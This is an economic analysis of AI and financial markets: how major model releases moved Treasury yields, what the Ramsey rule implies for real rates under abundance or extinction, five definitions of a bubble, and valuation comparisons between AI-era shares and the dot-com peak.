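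MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) gives a reason to expect AI borrowing to have a smaller effect on Treasury yields. Investors now require a larger yield premium on many hyperscalers' bonds than they did in 2025, so those bonds compete less directly with Treasuries. But any rise in rates caused by this borrowing is bad for shareholders, because it raises the discount rate without raising expected growth.

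### Why abundance and extinction should both raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues first argued in a January 2023 blog post that investors who expected AI to transform the world soon would push up long-term real interest rates, meaning interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. Their starting point is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption, and ρ combines people's impatience with the yearly chance that they will die before they can spend their savings. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define a good outcome from transformative AI as growth of more than 30% a year. At 30%, the formula gives a real rate of 31%.

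The prospect of extinction raises ρ, because nobody gains from saving for a year in which everyone is dead. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds about five percentage points to the interest rate. A high real rate is therefore consistent with investors expecting either abundance or catastrophe, but a low one suggests that they expect neither. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low in 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

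Their evidence that growth raises real rates comes from forecasts and bond yields in up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectation of long-term growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. This matches the first row of the table, where expected growth rises more than rates and share prices go up. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and ordinary forecast revisions are a poor guide to how a jump to 30% growth would affect rates.

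The rule also has exceptions. If AI makes future growth more uncertain, people may save more in case things go badly. When growth follows a bell-shaped distribution, this extra saving lowers the interest rate by the variance of growth divided by 2σ². With σ at 0.5, raising the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 10 percentage points lowers the rate by 1.9 points, which nearly cancels the effect of an extra point of growth. Rates might also stay low if AI creates new products so desirable that extra money remains valuable to people even when they are rich.

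Central bankers also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise the natural rate, which is the short-term real rate once temporary shocks have passed. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, thinks AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates.

Estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. If the whole rise reflected a new chance of abundance or extinction, that chance would be about 1% a year, or nearly 10% over a decade. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tests whether the rise happened around AI news by adding up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate over three-day windows around major model releases. Over those windows, the estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total. Christensen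 and Rudebusch attribute about a fifth of the overall rise to news about the government's finances and none of it to Federal Reserve meetings, and they call the rise a puzzle.

### Bond yields around model releases

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026). The revised version is an event study of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side.

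Long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries, whose payments rise with consumer prices, also fell. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so investors were paying more for government bonds. The price of a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises about 1% when its yield falls from 4.25% to 4.15%.

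Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that news leaked, since outside testers sometimes had early access to the models. A leak a week or so before the release is plausible, but they don't show that bond traders knew what the testers knew.

The study used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to tell whether each release was good news about AI progress. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which counted as good news, and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the good-news releases.

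Andrews and Farboodi then tested whether chance could explain the falls. In one test they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. In another they kept the real dates but shifted the yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, after allowing for the many bonds tested.

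| Test | All releases, 15 days each side | All releases, 30 days each side | Good news, 15 days each side | Good news, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |

For the bad-news releases, every such probability was above 70%. In a third test, yields fell more when the Metaculus date moved earlier by a larger amount, but only in the shorter window.

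The results for good news over the shorter window are hard to dismiss as luck. They are less convincing over 30 days, the window Andrews and Farboodi prefer. The direction was still downward when they left out any three releases, or controlled for economic surprises and market volatility. But the releases are so close together that their windows overlap. Thirty windows of 31 trading days total 930 days, in a period with only about 800. Separating the effects of overlapping releases requires assuming that those effects add together.

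The paper first circulated as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). That version covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, including DeepSeek. In its abstract, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls as lower expected growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. The 2026 version covers nearly twice as many releases, puts more emphasis on the difference between good and bad news, and gives more weight to other explanations.

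*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, by the bond fund manager PIMCO, finds a similar pattern with a simpler method. It looks at the real interest rate that markets expect for the five years starting five years from now. That rate rose by about one percentage point after January 2023, but it fell by about one point in total on 43 days with major model releases, so something else must have pushed it up by about two points on the other days.

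### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi calculate how much beliefs would have to change if everyone shared the gains and losses from AI. Each release would have to lower expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lower the perceived yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would fall by 1.5 points, or the perceived yearly chance of one of those extreme outcomes would fall by 2.9 points.

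Both explanations are hard to believe. The first requires investors to have become much gloomier about growth during three years of rapid progress in AI. The second requires them to have seen at least a 2.9% yearly chance of an extreme outcome in 2022, then lowered that estimate as the models improved. Andrews and Farboodi also found that a change in the chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Such a change should affect ordinary and inflation-protected Treasuries of the same maturity equally, but the prices of ordinary ones rose by more at longer maturities.

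Greater uncertainty could make people save more and push yields down. But if investors had become less sure about long-run growth, yields on the most distant years should have fallen most, and Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern. Their test, though, concerns uncertainty about the whole economy. PIMCO suggests that people may save more because they fear losing their own jobs, and they could lose them even if total growth were certain.

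AI could also make some people richer and others poorer. In a model by Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most human work and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that wealth in the model moves towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the safe rate may expect to consume less.

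Such a fall in interest rates would not help shareholders much. With a safe rate of zero and a premium of 20%, a company growing at 11% forever is worth about 11 times next year's cash. The economist Ricardo Caballero describes a scenario that is better for shareholders, in which AI makes wealthy people richer and they save much of the gain. Their saving lowers interest rates and helps support high share prices.

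The last explanation is that AI improves the government's finances. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), start from official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue but save only $43 billion of mandatory spending, on programmes such as Medicare. Faster growth would do the opposite, leaving more money to pay bondholders. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, even after allowing for higher real interest rates, and lower yields by about 0.7 points.

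Around the 17 releases in the earlier study, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. On Kung and colleagues' figures, that fall would require only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release, or 0.2 points for all 17, which is much more believable than a loss of 1.5 points.

Their valuation of government debt has the same weakness as many valuations of AI shares. They expect deficits over the next 30 years with a present value of $12.5 trillion, so surpluses after 2055 must have a present value of about $44.6 trillion to support the debt's market value of $32.1 trillion. Congress could also use the gains from AI to cut taxes, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. Bove (2026) reports another estimate by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve that AI could reduce the deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that disruption from AI could cancel more than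 half of that reduction.

Andrews and Farboodi found little direct support for the public-finance explanation. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases. Yields on highly rated company bonds also fell around good news. If only the government had become safer, the gap between those yields and Treasury yields should have widened, but it did not. This comparison is not decisive, because AI might have made companies safer at the same time. PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for locking up their money for years. Better government finances could explain that half, but so could greater demand for safe assets.

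### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, casts doubt on the idea that bond investors are responding to AI progress itself. The paper examined 47 releases, 23 of open-weight models and 24 of closed ones, which customers can use only through the company that controls them. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after, long-term Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about as much for open ones. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

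Investors may expect closed and open AI models to benefit different people. A better closed model would bring profits to a few companies and their wealthy shareholders, whose saving could lower interest rates. A better open model may spread the gains more widely, or lead many companies to borrow to build their own systems. If so, open releases should be bad for the labs' shares. Björkegren found some sign that AI-related technology shares had lower returns around open releases than around closed ones, but the results were too noisy to be conclusive.

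The rise around open releases is the less certain half of the result, since in some tests it was indistinguishable from the general trend in yields. Björkegren also found that it made no meaningful difference whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their dates earlier or later, which conflicts with the main finding of Andrews and Farboodi. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker. The claim that good news about AI lowers yields should be treated as tentative until someone explains the disagreement.

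### Whether shareholders and bondholders can both be right

Many AI share prices could be right without an economic transformation. Anthropic's price of about $2.2 trillion could be right if its annual revenue reached $530 billion in six years. That is less than 2% of the present US economy. Even if all of it were new output, it would add only about 0.3 points a year to growth. With σ at one, real interest rates would rise by the same 0.3 points, which would be hard to notice beside the unexplained rise since 2020. Investors can therefore expect nearly ordinary growth when they price bonds and still expect Anthropic to become enormous.

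The two beliefs are harder to reconcile if a share price depends on something like Wachter and Wachter's singularity scenario, in which the economy becomes 58% larger. Spread over ten years, that adds 4.7 percentage points a year to growth, and with σ at one it should raise real interest rates by as much. An investor who forecasts profits from that scenario but discounts them at today's rates has left out this rise. The investor could cite Maresca's model in defence, since rates in it stay low despite rapid growth, but would then have to accept its huge equity premium too.

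Share price reactions to model releases don't settle the question. If yields fell by 0.1 percentage points and only the discount rate changed, a share worth 25 times next year's cash flow should gain about 2.6%. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia. But if Nvidia typically moves 3% in a day, chance alone would move it by about 23% over 60 trading days. An average over 30 releases would still be uncertain by at least four percentage points, which is too much to detect a 2.6% gain.

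Treasury yields held steady while Nvidia's shares fell in the autumn of 2026. If investors had stopped expecting AI to speed up the whole economy, the Ramsey rule implies that yields should have fallen too. Inflation worries may have offset such a fall, but a simpler explanation is that shareholders became less sure how much of the money from AI companies like Nvidia would keep, which has little effect on Treasury yields.

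## What counts as a bubble

Nvidia lost about $1.5 trillion of market value between mid-September and early December 2026. Whether that was a bubble bursting depends partly on what "bubble" means. Investors and economists use the word in at least five senses, and a share can be a bubble in one sense but not in another.

### A price above fundamental value

*Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Xiong, 2013) gives the usual definition of a bubble as a period in which an asset's price exceeds its fundamental value. A share's fundamental value is the discounted value of the cash its owners can expect, excluding any gain from selling the share. To show that a share is in a bubble, an analyst has to estimate that cash and choose a discount rate, using only what people could have known at the time.

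Occasionally a bubble is easy to prove. Between 2005 and 2008, eighteen Chinese companies issued put warrants, which gave their owners the right to sell the company's shares at a fixed price. When the stock market soared, most of these rights became almost worthless, because nobody would choose to sell for less than the market price. Investors traded the warrants frantically anyway. At its peak, one warrant cost more than the fixed price, which was the most it could ever pay, so no forecast could justify what investors paid for it. The warrants also show that a bubble needn't end in a crash, since their average price sank gradually as they approached expiry.

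AI shares have no such ceiling, because nobody knows the most that Nvidia or Anthropic could earn.

### An excess that investors expect to grow

Investors may knowingly pay more than fundamental value if they expect the excess to grow. Economists call this a rational bubble. If B is the excess, the condition, as Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write it, is

Bₜ = Eₜ[Mₜ₊₁ × Bₜ₊₁]

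Here E is the average that investors expect in year t. M converts next year's money into today's value, giving less weight to money that arrives when people are already well off. If investors require a 9% return whatever happens, M is 1/1.09, and the excess must grow by 9% a year on average.

Suppose a share costs $35, of which $25 is the value of dividends that start at $1 next year and grow by 5% a year, and $10 is excess. These figures imply that investors require a return of 9% a year. If the excess has a 10% chance of vanishing each year, it must grow by 21% in every year it survives to give them that return on average. It has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If it does, it would make up $68 of a $109 share price, and the dividend yield (next year's dividend divided by the price) would have fallen from 2.9% to 1.5%.

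A falling dividend yield is therefore the sign to look for. *Rational Bubbles* (2024) shows that a share can't contain a rational bubble if its dividend yield settles at any positive level. *Bubble Economics* (2023) uses an exact test: there is a bubble only if the yields of all future years add up to a finite total. The total is infinite if the yield stays at 4%, but finite if the yield shrinks by a tenth every year. Past data can't show what the yield will do in the end.

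*General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025) argues that recent share prices are consistent with such a bubble. If prices rise while companies' fundamentals hardly improve, yields fall towards zero and nearly all of an investor's return comes from rising prices. This doesn't describe Nvidia well, because its profits have soared. If its shares had become increasingly overpriced, its forward multiple would also have risen, but it has fallen far below its five-year average.

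A rational bubble doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. In *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, Hirano and Toda (2023) prove that in a broad class of models a bubble must arise when two conditions hold in the long run: the economy grows faster than the asset's dividends, and those dividends grow faster than the interest rate that would prevail if people couldn't trade. AI shareholders expect something close to the opposite of the first condition, at least for the next decade, with these companies' cash growing faster than the economy.

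### Optimists who hope to resell

The economists Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that disagreement can also lift a price above what any buyer thinks the asset will pay. Xiong illustrates this with an asset that pays $100 after two pieces of good news, $50 after one good and one bad, and nothing after two bad. The interest rate is zero. Investors A and B both start out thinking that good and bad news are equally likely each time, so both expect $50. After the first piece of news, A will still put the chance of good news at 50%, but B will raise it to 80% if the first piece was good and lower it to 20% if it was bad.

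| First news | Worth to A | Worth to B | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $75 | $90 | $90 |
| Bad | $25 | $10 | $25 |

If neither investor can sell short, the more optimistic one sets the price each time. If the later price is equally likely to be $90 or $25, the asset is worth $57.50 at the start, 15% more than the $50 either investor expects it to pay. Each would pay the extra for the chance to sell to the other when the other values the asset more.

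*Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2002) presents a fuller model, in which investors trust their own information too much. Every buyer gets the same chance to resell, so even small disagreements can produce a large excess if people trade often. Unlike a rational bubble, this excess doesn't have to keep growing, and it can occur in an asset with an end date, like the Chinese warrants.

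The evidence for a bubble of this kind would be heavy trading, obstacles to short selling, and a price that drops when more shares come onto the market. In *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2005), the overpricing depends on how many shares people can trade, and that number jumps when insiders become free to sell. The best-known case is Palm, a maker of handheld computers. In 2000 its parent, 3Com, sold 5% of Palm to the public. At the market price, the remaining 95% was worth $23 billion more than the whole of 3Com, which still owned it. At first, short sellers had trouble finding Palm shares to borrow. The gap closed over the following months as they found more.

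Anthropic has also sold only about 5% of its shares. Insiders usually can't sell until some months after a listing. Investors know these sales are coming, so if Anthropic's price fell when they began, news about its profits probably wouldn't be the cause. Nvidia fits this definition much less well, because its shares are plentiful and easy to sell short.

### Grantham's price trend

In *Valuing AI* (2026), Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the fund manager GMO, counts an asset class as a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. If prices varied around the trend in a bell curve, they would be that high about 2% of the time. This definition doesn't require a forecast of cash flows.

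GMO studied more than 300 such cases. In some, the price never returned to its old trend, as with oil after 1970 and Indian shares as the economy became more capitalist. But in large developed stock markets, Grantham writes, prices had always returned to trend, as in the US after 1929, 1972 and 2000. The exception so far is the US market since its peak in December 2021. The S&P 500 fell 25% in 2022, but in Grantham's account the arrival of ChatGPT ended the decline early.

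In January, Grantham argued that the US market had long been in a bubble and would eventually fall back to its trend, and that profits and the economy would fall with it. He did not think the end was imminent, because the most speculative shares had not yet collapsed and safer ones were not yet doing much better than the rest.

The historical record is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than 300 cases suggest, because the American stock market has had only three completed examples. The criterion also can't distinguish a bubble from a lasting change in profits. If AI permanently doubled companies' profits, share prices would double at an unchanged multiple, and the market would probably count as a bubble. "Sooner or later" also sets no deadline, so nearly five years after the 2021 peak, the forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted. The 36% fall in chip shares since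 June doesn't settle it, because Grantham's forecast is about the whole market.

### Booms that depend on credit

Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, two economists who studied financial crises, saw lending as central to bubbles. In their account, optimism about something new leads banks to lend too freely. Companies then borrow and build too much, and the boom collapses when they can't deliver what they promised.

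Xiong gives an example using the same asset, but with fixed beliefs. Pessimists always put the chance of good news at 50% and value the asset at $50. Optimists always put it at 80% and value the asset at $80, but they have only $40. They can't buy all of it with their own money, so the price stays at $50. If the pessimists lend them $25 against the asset, the optimists can pay $65. After one piece of bad news, the optimists lose everything and the price falls 62% to $25.

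But if the optimists were right about the odds, the asset was cheap at $65. A credit boom can ruin investors even if the price never exceeded fundamental value. The evidence for a credit boom is debt that grows faster than the income available to repay it, and purchases that stop when lenders withdraw.

AI partly fits the description of a bubble. Edward Chancellor, a financial historian who wrote the second half of *Valuing AI*, cites a Reuters report that yearly borrowing tied to AI and data centres rose from $166 billion in 2023 to $625 billion in 2025. But the hyperscalers still earn large profits from other businesses, and ordinary households haven't borrowed heavily to take part the way they did before the 2008 housing crash. The description fits specialists such as CoreWeave better than Alphabet.

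### Overpriced shares and overbuilt capacity

Capacity is overbuilt if its future income doesn't cover its cost, including the return investors require. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres whose future income is worth only $70 billion today. It has wasted $30 billion. If investors realise this at once, its shares lose $30 billion of value, and anyone who buys them afterwards pays a fair price. Another company's data centres cost $100 billion and are worth $130 billion, but its shares trade for $200 billion in total. Those shares are overpriced even though the company hasn't overbuilt.

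In practice the two often occur together. Chancellor reports that British railway investment in the 1840s peaked at around 7% of national income, and that the builders built three lines between London and Peterborough. Railway shares fell by more than 65%. In 2000, internet traffic was doubling once a year, but telecom companies justified laying huge amounts of fibre-optic cable by claiming that it was doubling every hundred days, which would be more than twelvefold growth in a year.

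High share prices encourage overbuilding because they let companies raise money cheaply. Xiong also describes a theory in which shareholders knowingly reward managers for unprofitable projects that excite the market, because they plan to sell before the losses appear.

Companies can overbuild even if their shares aren't overpriced. Chancellor thinks the hyperscalers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps building for fear that a rival will win, and together they build too much. Well-informed shareholders could foresee this and pay less for the shares. Empty data centres in 2029 would therefore be evidence of overbuilding, but they would show that today's shares are overpriced only if today's buyers expected fewer of them to be empty.

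### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and concluded that there was no reliable evidence that such declines are ever predictable.

Fama's main objection is that any test of whether a price is right also tests the model used to calculate the right price. He says on The Joe Walker Podcast's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?* that nobody can test whether prices reflect all available information without first defining what counts as risk and how much return it should earn. If a share looks too expensive, either investors or the analyst may have made a mistake.

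Wang and Chen propose a measure that subtracts the logarithm of a share's estimated value from the logarithm of its price, so a positive number means that the share looks expensive. With Nvidia at about $150, Morningstar's estimate of $280 gives −0.62. A pessimist who thought the shares were worth $100 would get +0.41. The price is the same in both calculations, so the results differ only because the estimates of value do.

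One reply is to look for cases that need no model. In a 2016 debate filmed by Chicago Booth Review, the economist Richard Thaler told Fama about an investment fund with the ticker CUBA. It owned no Cuban assets, and for years its shares had traded at 10% to 15% below the value of its investments. When President Obama announced plans to ease relations with Cuba, the shares jumped to a premium of 70%, though the value of the investments hadn't changed. Fama called this an anecdote. Thaler answered that such cases are the few in which anyone can compare price with value, and that investors who get those wrong probably get harder ones wrong too.

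Thaler's cases show that prices can be badly wrong, but they are weaker evidence about the largest companies in the world, because a small fund can be mispriced without attracting enough money to correct the price.

The other reply is that several kinds of evidence together can distinguish an overpriced market from a fairly priced one, even when one kind can't. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a market is overpriced, then finds three warning signs, each twice as likely in an overpriced market as in a fairly priced one. If the signs are independent, the analyst's estimate should rise to 67%. If all three have the same cause, they count as one sign, and the estimate should rise only to 33%. The second case is a serious possibility for AI, because a genuine technological advance could by itself produce high prices, excited news coverage and a rush of companies selling shares.

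Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tried this approach on past booms and found that some combinations of signs helped to predict crashes and poor returns. Such predictions are also the hardest to explain away with Fama's objection. With a different model of risk, it is easy to explain why a share should return 6% a year instead of 9%, but much harder to explain why people would hold a share on which they should expect to lose money.

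### Four test cases

The definitions that refer to fundamental value or resale give different answers in simple cases.

| Case | Price above fundamental value? | Rational bubble? | Optimists hoping to resell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer pays $100 for a one-in-four chance of $400 and gets nothing | No | No | No |
| A company that will close in three years, worth $249, sells for $300 | Yes | No, because the excess can't outlast the company | Only if buyers are counting on resale |
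| A technology succeeds but its investors lose money | Only if they overpaid, given what they knew | Only if they expected the excess to keep growing | Only if they paid extra for the chance to resell |
| The expected cash is worth less than the price, which holds only while others believe in it | Yes | Yes, if the excess should grow at the required return | Yes, if disagreement and limits on short selling keep the price up |

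Whether a market counts as a credit boom depends on how much people borrowed, and whether it counts as a bubble in Grantham's sense depends on how far the price stood above its trend. Under Grantham's criterion, a market where every share is fairly priced could count as a bubble, while a market overpriced by a fifth might not.

A technology's success proves little about whether investors paid reasonable prices. Edison Electric's shares rose from under $200 in early 1879 to over $3,000 in 1880 and were back below $200 a year later, although electric light went on to replace gas. Amazon's shares lost over 90% in the dot-com crash, but by January 2026 the company was worth nearly $2.5 trillion. Investors may lose money because they paid too much, because they made a reasonable bet on the wrong company, or because the gains went to customers through competition.

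The last case is easy to confuse with ordinary investing, in which almost every buyer also depends on what the next one will pay. The price exceeds fundamental value only if the cash that eventually arrives is not enough, on a sensible forecast, to repay the whole chain of owners. (In some companies the belief also affects the cash. A lab that needs outside money may fail because investors expect it to.)

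### How a fairly priced share can fall by half

If the duration argument shows only that AI share prices are fragile, it does not show a bubble under any of the five definitions. The further claim that prices are too high is about fundamental value, and supporting it requires the kind of evidence that Fama says is hard to get.

The duration argument is that investors expect too much cash, not that they are paying for something beyond the cash, so it isn't a claim about a rational bubble. The resale definition applies only if sceptics also can't easily bet against the shares, which is more plausible for Anthropic than for Nvidia. The credit definition applies to the extent that borrowed money pays for the chips. Grantham's criterion doesn't take duration into account.

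The company whose cash grows 25% a year until year ten and 4% a year afterwards is worth $84 for each dollar of next year's cash, or $39 if the fast growth stops after year five. If investors correctly put the chance of the long boom at 90%, the fair price is $79.50. If they then learn that the boom will be short, the price falls by 51%. Among ten such companies with independent fortunes, on average one share price would halve and nine would rise by about 6%, and someone who owned all ten would have earned a fair return.

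Nobody overpaid for the share that halved, but if its price had risen for long enough beforehand, it would still fit the loose definition of a bubble that Xiong borrows from Kindleberger for historical episodes: "an upward price movement over an extended range that then implodes". That definition can only be applied after the fall, and it covers unlucky and foolish investments alike. The fortunes of AI companies are also linked, so all ten shares might halve together. That would hurt investors much more, but it would still not prove that the original price was wrong.

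### Wang and Chen's assessment, layer by layer

Wang and Chen argued in May 2026 that asking whether "AI" is a bubble is too crude, because some parts of the industry could be overpriced while others are not. They compared what supports each part with what could go wrong.

| Layer | What supports its value | What could make it overpriced |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Real sales, high margins, scarcity | Investors assume the shortage will last; a few customers place most orders |
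| Cloud companies | Loyal business customers, strong finances | They build to defend their position and earn low returns |
| Data centres and power | Scarce sites and electricity | The buildings' loans may outlast the demand for them |
| AI labs | Fast adoption | High computing costs, interchangeable models, unclear private deals |
| Applications | Useful specialised tools | Customers can easily switch |

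They also cover AI agents and start-ups funded by venture capital. They conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", and see the most bubble-like features in highly valued private labs, applications that make little profit, speculative data-centre projects, and assets whose value depends mainly on distant productivity gains.

The comparison usefully shows that the layers have very different amounts of profit behind them, but not that any layer's price exceeds its fundamental value. Wang and Chen describe several statistical tests and a way to combine them, but they say they present no new estimates. They calculate no fundamental values and give no layer a score. In their research plan, they offer the idea that bubble evidence is stronger in private labs, applications and speculative data centres as a hypothesis for others to test, then repeat it almost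 unchanged as their central finding.

Some of the warning signs are also ambiguous. Every long-duration share depends on distant gains, including fairly priced ones. And the rule for whether data centres pay for themselves counts only a fraction of the current year's spending as wear. If a company spends $100 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years, annual wear eventually reaches $100 billion. The rule counts only $20 billion, so data centres could pass this test and still lose money.

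Share prices since May have not followed Wang and Chen's ranking. Chip shares, which they thought had strong support, have fallen heavily since June, while Anthropic, in one of the layers that worried them most, trades well above its offer price. This doesn't refute the ranking, because prices can move away from fundamental value as well as towards it. But the decline in chip shares does show that real profits today don't protect a share from a large fall.

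The word "localized" is the hardest part to defend, because the layers depend on one another for revenue. If the labs' valuations rest on revenue that will never come, some of the chipmakers' expected revenue will never come either. Wang and Chen recognise this circular dependence and propose testing it with data on who buys from whom. To show that a bubble was confined to labs and application companies, they would have to value the chipmakers without the orders that investors in those companies are funding.

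## Evidence from valuations, the dot-com comparison and statistical tests

People who call AI shares a bubble often compare them with internet shares at the peak of the dot-com boom in March 2000. The strength of the comparison depends on the measure used. US shares were almost as expensive this September as they were in March 2000 by one common measure, but by another they were cheaper in November than at any time in the previous three years.

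### The market now and in March 2000

CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, looks the worst of the valuation measures. It divides the price of an index by the ten-year average of its inflation-adjusted earnings. Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, puts the S&P 500's CAPE at 40.3, using data to 9 September. It was last that high in late 1999, when it reached 44.2.

The forward multiple, which uses forecast earnings, looks much less alarming. It peaked at 24.4 on 23 March 2000, according to FactSet data republished by Publicnow. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) reported a multiple of 17.7 for 5 November 2026.

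| Measure | Dot-com peak | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 44.2 (late 1999) | 40.3 (9 September) |
| Forward multiple of the S&P 500 | 24.4 (23 March 2000) | 17.7 (5 November) |
| Price of the leading equipment supplier | Cisco: about 200 times past earnings | Nvidia: 15 times past earnings (20 November) |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | About 27% | Almost 40% (September) |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | Just over 6% | 5.02% (4 December) |

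Shares also compare better with bonds than they did in 2000. Shares then traded at 24.4 times forecast earnings, so $100 of shares came with $4.10 of expected annual profit, while $100 of Treasury bonds paid more than $6 a year. Shares now trade at 17.7 times forecast earnings, so the expected profit is about $5.60, and bonds pay about $5. Investors in 2000 therefore needed much more growth to make shares worth owning than they do now.

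The biggest difference from the dot-com era is profits. In 1999, Nasdaq companies as a group earned 9% on their book value, and in 2000 they lost 3%. Nvidia now keeps 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. But the market depends on fewer companies than it did then, so a problem at Nvidia or Microsoft would do more damage to the index than the same problem at Cisco did.

New share issues are harder to compare. Jay Ritter, an economist who tracks stock market listings, counted 476 in the US in 1999, with an average first-day gain of 71%. Anthropic's shares gained 17% on their first day. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised $156 billion this year. All the new listings of 1999 and 2000 raised about $130 billion, or roughly $250 billion in today's money. The dot-com craze was for hundreds of small companies, many with hardly any revenue, while this year's money has gone mostly to a few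 enormous ones.

The hyperscalers' use of debt is moving closer to the dot-com pattern. Telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay cable, and one of them, WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002 owing about $41 billion. The hyperscalers are far more profitable than WorldCom was, but their free cash flow has shrunk and they increasingly borrow to build data centers.

### Why CAPE looks extreme when the forward multiple does not

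The CAPE and the forward multiple differ because profits have risen fast. Suppose a company's inflation-adjusted earnings were $10 a share for eight years, then $20, then $30. Its ten-year average is $13. If analysts expect another $30 next year and the share costs $520, its CAPE is 40 and its forward multiple is about 17. If earnings stay at $30, the CAPE will also fall to about 17 once the older years have dropped out of the average. If earnings go back to $13, buyers will have paid 40 times earnings.

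The S&P 500 looks much like this company. Dividing the CAPE by the forward multiple suggests that analysts expect next year's earnings to be about 2.3 times the ten-year average, compared with about 1.8 times in early 2000. If earnings had grown steadily by 3% a year after inflation, next year's would be only 17% above the average. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different dates and CAPE counts write-offs that analysts' forecasts usually leave out. Which measure is the better guide therefore depends mostly on whether there is an earnings bubble, meaning that profits themselves are unsustainably high.

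Rising profit forecasts also explain why the forward multiple has dropped this year. Butters, an analyst at FactSet, put it at 23.1 on 29 October 2025 and attributed its earlier rise mainly to higher share prices. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) gave 22.2 in mid-January. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026), citing an analysis by Yardeni Research, reported that by 21 October forecast earnings had risen 31% since the start of the year while the index had gained 13.3%. Share prices then fell, and in November FactSet (2026) reported the lowest multiple in more than three years.

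24/7 Wall St. goes too far in claiming that anyone who calls this market expensive is using out-of-date arithmetic. The multiple of 17.7 is below the five-year average of 19.8 and the ten-year average of 19.1, but slightly above the fifteen-year average of 17.6. The ten-year average has also risen from 18.1 in November 2024, because it now covers more of the boom. The 25-year average was 16.4 that month.

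Earnings forecasts can also be wrong. MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) reports that over the past 25 years, analysts have overestimated the index's earnings a year ahead by 5.9% on average. An error of that size would only raise a multiple of 17.7 to 18.7. For buyers to have paid as high a multiple as in March 2000, earnings would have to come in 27% below forecast. That is unusual but possible, since S&P 500 operating earnings fell by about 31% in 2001.

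This year, by contrast, analysts' forecasts were too low. In October 2025 they expected earnings of $304.88 per index share for 2026. By 3 December the figure had risen by a fifth, to $367.07. Investors who paid 23.1 times forecast earnings therefore paid about 20 times what the companies went on to earn. Analysts forecast $427.70 for 2027.

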